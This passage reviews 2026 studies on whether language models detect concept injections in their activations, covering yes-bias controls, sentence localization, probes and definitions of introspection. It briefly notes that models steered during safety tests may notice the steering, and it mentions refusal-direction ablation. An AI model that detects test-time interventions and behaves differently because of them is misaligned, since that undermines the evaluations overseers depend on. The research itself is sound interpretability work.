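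Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest that the last layers may weaken the signal because training discourages models from claiming unusual abilities, but they did not test this. They cite evidence from *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), which traced detection in Gemma3-27B to features that respond to an injection. These features switch off later "gate" features that otherwise produce a default "no". Ablating directions linked to refusal raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false positives from 0% to 7.3%.

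### Twenty-four prompts

Success with one document could be luck, so Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested every combination of four descriptions of the intervention and six background options, one of which was no text. They defined accuracy as the average of the probability of "yes" with an injection and the probability of "no" without one, so chance is 50%.

| Description of the intervention | Background text | Accuracy |
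|---|---|---|
| True: a concept injected into activations | None | 50% |
| True | Document on introspection | 70% |
| False: fine-tuned weights | Document on introspection | 84% |
| Vague: a concept made "more salient" | None | 68% |
| Vague | Meaningless filler | 84% |

The prompt that combined the true description with a poetic text about attention did worse than chance, as injection lowered the probability of "yes" below its usual 47%. A researcher who tried only the plain prompt would have reported a null result. Testing only the poetic text might have led them to conclude that injection makes the model deny everything.

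The false description worked at least as well as the true one, so the model apparently could not identify the kind of intervention. The vague question also did well, but it asks only whether some concept seems particularly salient. As Pearson-Vogel and colleagues acknowledge, if the injection makes "bread" unusually active, the model could answer "yes" without detecting that anything had been done to it.

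The best prompt also differed between models. In Qwen2.5-72B, the document on introspection raised accuracy with the true description from 55% to 88.6%. In Llama-3.3-70B, it lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, largely because false positives rose to 97%. The probability of "yes" with an injection must have been about 73%, since (0.73 + 0.03) / 2 = 0.38. Because Llama said "yes" so often without an injection, an injection had almost no room to raise the rate of "yes" answers. Someone who tested Llama only with the document that worked in Qwen could have wrongly concluded that Llama detects nothing.

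### A general push towards "yes"

Injection might make a model more likely to say "yes", whatever the question. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues checked this with unrelated questions. Factual questions with clear answers shifted by less than 0.2 percentage points, but four questions that often confuse the model, such as "Do snakes have eyelids?", shifted by up to 25.8 points. With the true description, the injection question shifted by up to 39.1 points, but with several of the background texts it shifted less than the confusing questions did. Injection therefore seems to affect some answers that the model is unsure of, even when the questions have nothing to do with its activations.

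Random vectors of the same length raised the probability of "yes" by an average of 0.24 points, compared with 21.1 for concept vectors. This rules out a general effect of any disturbance that size, but it doesn't rule out a push towards "yes" that is specific to concept vectors.

The tiny shift on factual questions is also less reassuring than it looks, because a sizeable change in logits can barely move a probability that is near zero. In vgel's earlier experiment, injecting "cat" with the document present raised the probability of "yes" from 0.757% to 53.1% on the injection question, and from 0.001% to 0.005% on the factual ones. The first shift is about 13,000 times the second in percentage points. In logits, the shifts are roughly 5.0 and 1.6, so the factual questions moved about a third as far as the injection question.

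In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in logits for Llama 3.1 8B. They injected a concept into a single sentence, asked the model whether it had detected an injected thought there, and measured the "YES" logit minus the "NO" logit. Without an injection, the difference was −3.96. The strongest injection at the first layer raised it by 3.19. After correcting for the model's normal preference for "NO", they scored this as 97.3% accuracy.

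They then repeated the injections with questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" At the same layer and strength, the difference rose by 3.22. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the shifts on the two kinds of question correlated at 0.999 and differed by 0.01 logits on average. The push towards "YES" therefore explained all of the apparent detection in this task.

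This may not explain the results in larger models, because Lindsey ran similar controls on Opus 4.1 and found no increase in "yes" answers. But a model may be much more certain that people can't breathe underwater than that its activations are unaltered, so the most useful controls are questions that closely resemble the real one.

Lederman and Mahowald wrote several control questions and tested them mainly on Qwen3-235B. The questions kept the prompt's description of an experiment with 50% control trials, but asked something different, such as whether the model had hands it could feel or whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. When they injected a concept at layer 30 at the highest strength, the model said yes to these two questions 29% and 16.3% of the time, respectively. Both rates are high, but lower than the rate of yes answers to the question about injected thoughts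 at the same layer.

At many other layers, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B reported an injection in another model about as often as in themselves, although they had no evidence about the other model. Lederman and Mahowald therefore discount the reports from those layers. They also withdrew an argument that Qwen had direct access to its own state, which was based on Qwen reporting injections at early layers less often when asked about another model than when asked about itself. The prompt about the other model was longer, and when they asked Qwen about itself in a similarly long prompt, the rate was also low.

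The yes-or-no question can therefore miss a real signal when the model answers "no" by default, or give a false one when something pushes the model towards "yes".

### Asking where instead of whether

Hahami and colleagues replaced the question with two that a model can't answer correctly just because the injection pushes it towards "YES". In sentence localization, they showed the model ten numbered sentences, injected a concept into one, and asked which one it was. They moved the injection through all ten positions, so a preference for one number wouldn't improve the model's overall accuracy. In strength comparison, they injected the same concept into two sentences at different strengths, asked which injection was stronger, and then swapped the strengths.

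Llama 3.1 8B, whose yes-or-no answers had shown no detection, identified the right sentence up to 88% of the time and the stronger injection up to 83% of the time. These are the best results from many combinations of layer and strength, but luck can't explain them. Each localization score came from 500 predictions, so at the 10% chance level its standard error would be only 1.3 percentage points.

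*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, 2026) extended the tests to six models from two families. Its localization test used five sentences instead of ten. The paper reports the following best scores without extra training.

| Model | Task | Best accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | Which sentence | 20% or less | 20% |
| Llama 3B | Which sentence | About 65% | 20% |
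| Llama 8B | Which sentence | About 88% | 20% |
| Gemma 4, 2B | Which injection is stronger | About 85% | 50% |
| Gemma 4, 26B | Which injection is stronger | About 95% | 50% |

All the models with at least 2 billion parameters were reliably above chance on both tasks. Llama 1B was not, but after training on examples of its own altered activations, its average accuracy with ten sentences rose from 9.6% to 60.6%. A model of that size can therefore learn the task, but the earlier null result may still have been correct, because the training may have created the ability.

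The choice of layer mattered as much as the choice of question. In Llama 3.1 8B, localization worked for injections in about the first six layers and fell to chance or below from layer 11. Hahami and colleagues found that after an injection at layer 2, all 32 attention heads in layer 3 shifted their attention most towards the altered sentence, but the right answer emerged only gradually between layers 4 and 20. A later injection leaves too few layers for the answer to emerge. Lindsey's best layer was two thirds of the way through the model, so a researcher who copied that choice in Llama would have got a null result on localization.

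Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, found a similar dependence on the injection layer in OLMo 3 32B. With nine sentences and the same relative strength, the model was right 89.6% of the time when they injected at layer 0 and 37.7% of the time at layer 6. They chose layer 0 after seeing the results of a wider search, so 89.6% is a best case.

They also trained a linear probe to read the altered sentence's number from the activation at the last token of the prompt. Early in training, after 8.4 billion tokens, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's answers were at chance (11.1%). A researcher who relied on the answers would have concluded that the information was missing, when it was present in the activation but the model could not yet output it.

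### What the model may be detecting

The probe results also suggest that a model may not have to learn much to localize an injection. Even when the network's weights were random, the probe was right 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.3% for shuffled labels. An injection leaves a trace that attention spreads to later tokens, and the model may only need to learn to read it.

The trace might also reflect only that a sentence is odd. In informal experiments on Qwen2.5-14B with five sentences, the model found the injected sentence about 90% of the time. It picked that sentence just as often when asked which was the most abstract, but only 4.6% of the time when asked which it preferred. When one sentence contained typing errors and there was no injection, the model always named that sentence as the one with the injected thought. When one sentence had errors and another had an injection, it chose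 the one with errors 94% of the time.

However, not every oddity has this effect. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) tested localization among ten positions, and the models rarely picked out a concept word that was written in the text. Accuracy also stayed below chance when random directions were injected, which suggests that the concept's meaning matters as well as the size of the disturbance. But Rubin and colleagues' model must have been right on at least 79% of its random-direction trials, since these made up half the total and overall accuracy was 89.6%. Differences in the models and injection strengths may explain the disagreement.

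Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested whether models can tell an injection from another kind of oddity. They added a third condition in which nothing was injected, but the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reported real injections and rarely gave false positives on ordinary trials, as Claude had, but they often reported an injection in the third condition too. When "the prompt was manipulated" was offered as a separate answer, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

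Pearson-Vogel and colleagues point out that this failure is ambiguous. A strange prompt also changes the activations, so a model could have access to its internal state without knowing what caused the change. Lindsey has some evidence that Claude models can separate an injected concept from the text they read. When Lindsey injected a concept while a model read an unrelated sentence, all the Claude models could both copy the sentence correctly and name the concept more often than chance.

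Researchers also disagree about whether models can identify the injected concept. When Qwen3-235B reported an injection but named the wrong concept, it named "apple" 74.8% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to choose the injected concept from a numbered list of nine, shuffled each time. At layer 62, the choices carried 1.05 bits of information about the concept with the document and 0.61 without it, out of a possible 3.17. This was well above chance, but accuracy varied widely between concepts. With the document, the model chose "programming" 99.7% of the time when that was the injected concept, but it also chose "programming" 43% of the time on average across all nine injected concepts. It almost never identified cats or bread.

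### What "introspection" means in these papers

Researchers use "introspection" for several claims of different strength. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues use it for an accurate report that depends causally on the model's internal state and that an outsider could not make without special access. They suggest "concept-specific intervention reporting" as an alternative name. Lindsey also requires that the model has not inferred the state from its own output, and that it internally represents the state as its own and bases its report on that representation. Lindsey gives only indirect evidence for this last condition. None of these experiments was designed to show that a model is conscious or has feelings.

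Singh and colleagues make a similar condition central. They give the example of a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation exceeds a certain size. Its reports would be accurate and depend on the activations, but the program would not be monitoring itself in their sense. Even perfect accuracy can't distinguish such a rule from real self-monitoring.

| Possible explanation | What it can explain | What it cannot explain, or what is missing |
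|---|---|---|
| A push towards "yes" | Yes-or-no detection in Llama 3.1 8B | Finding the altered sentence |
| Noticing that something is odd | Finding the sentence; reports of injection after a strange prompt | Choosing the right concept from a shuffled list |
| Reading a trace of the injected concept | Choosing the concept from a list | Whether the model recognises the trace as part of its own state |
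| Monitoring its own state | All of the successful reports | A result that the simpler explanations cannot account for |

The evidence supports the second and third explanations for at least some models and prompts. This is enough to reject the claim that open models cannot detect injections at all. It also means that developers who steer a model's activations in safety tests can't assume the model won't notice. But it doesn't show that a model could reliably report its ordinary reasoning or goals, which nobody has injected.

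A model's failure to report an injection is not strong evidence against self-monitoring either. Singh and colleagues scored the models' answers, and the last layers may weaken information before it reaches an answer. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did not test whether the signal at layers 58 to 62 differs between an injection and a strange prompt. If the signal does differ, a model could fail Singh and colleagues' test even though it can tell the two apart internally.
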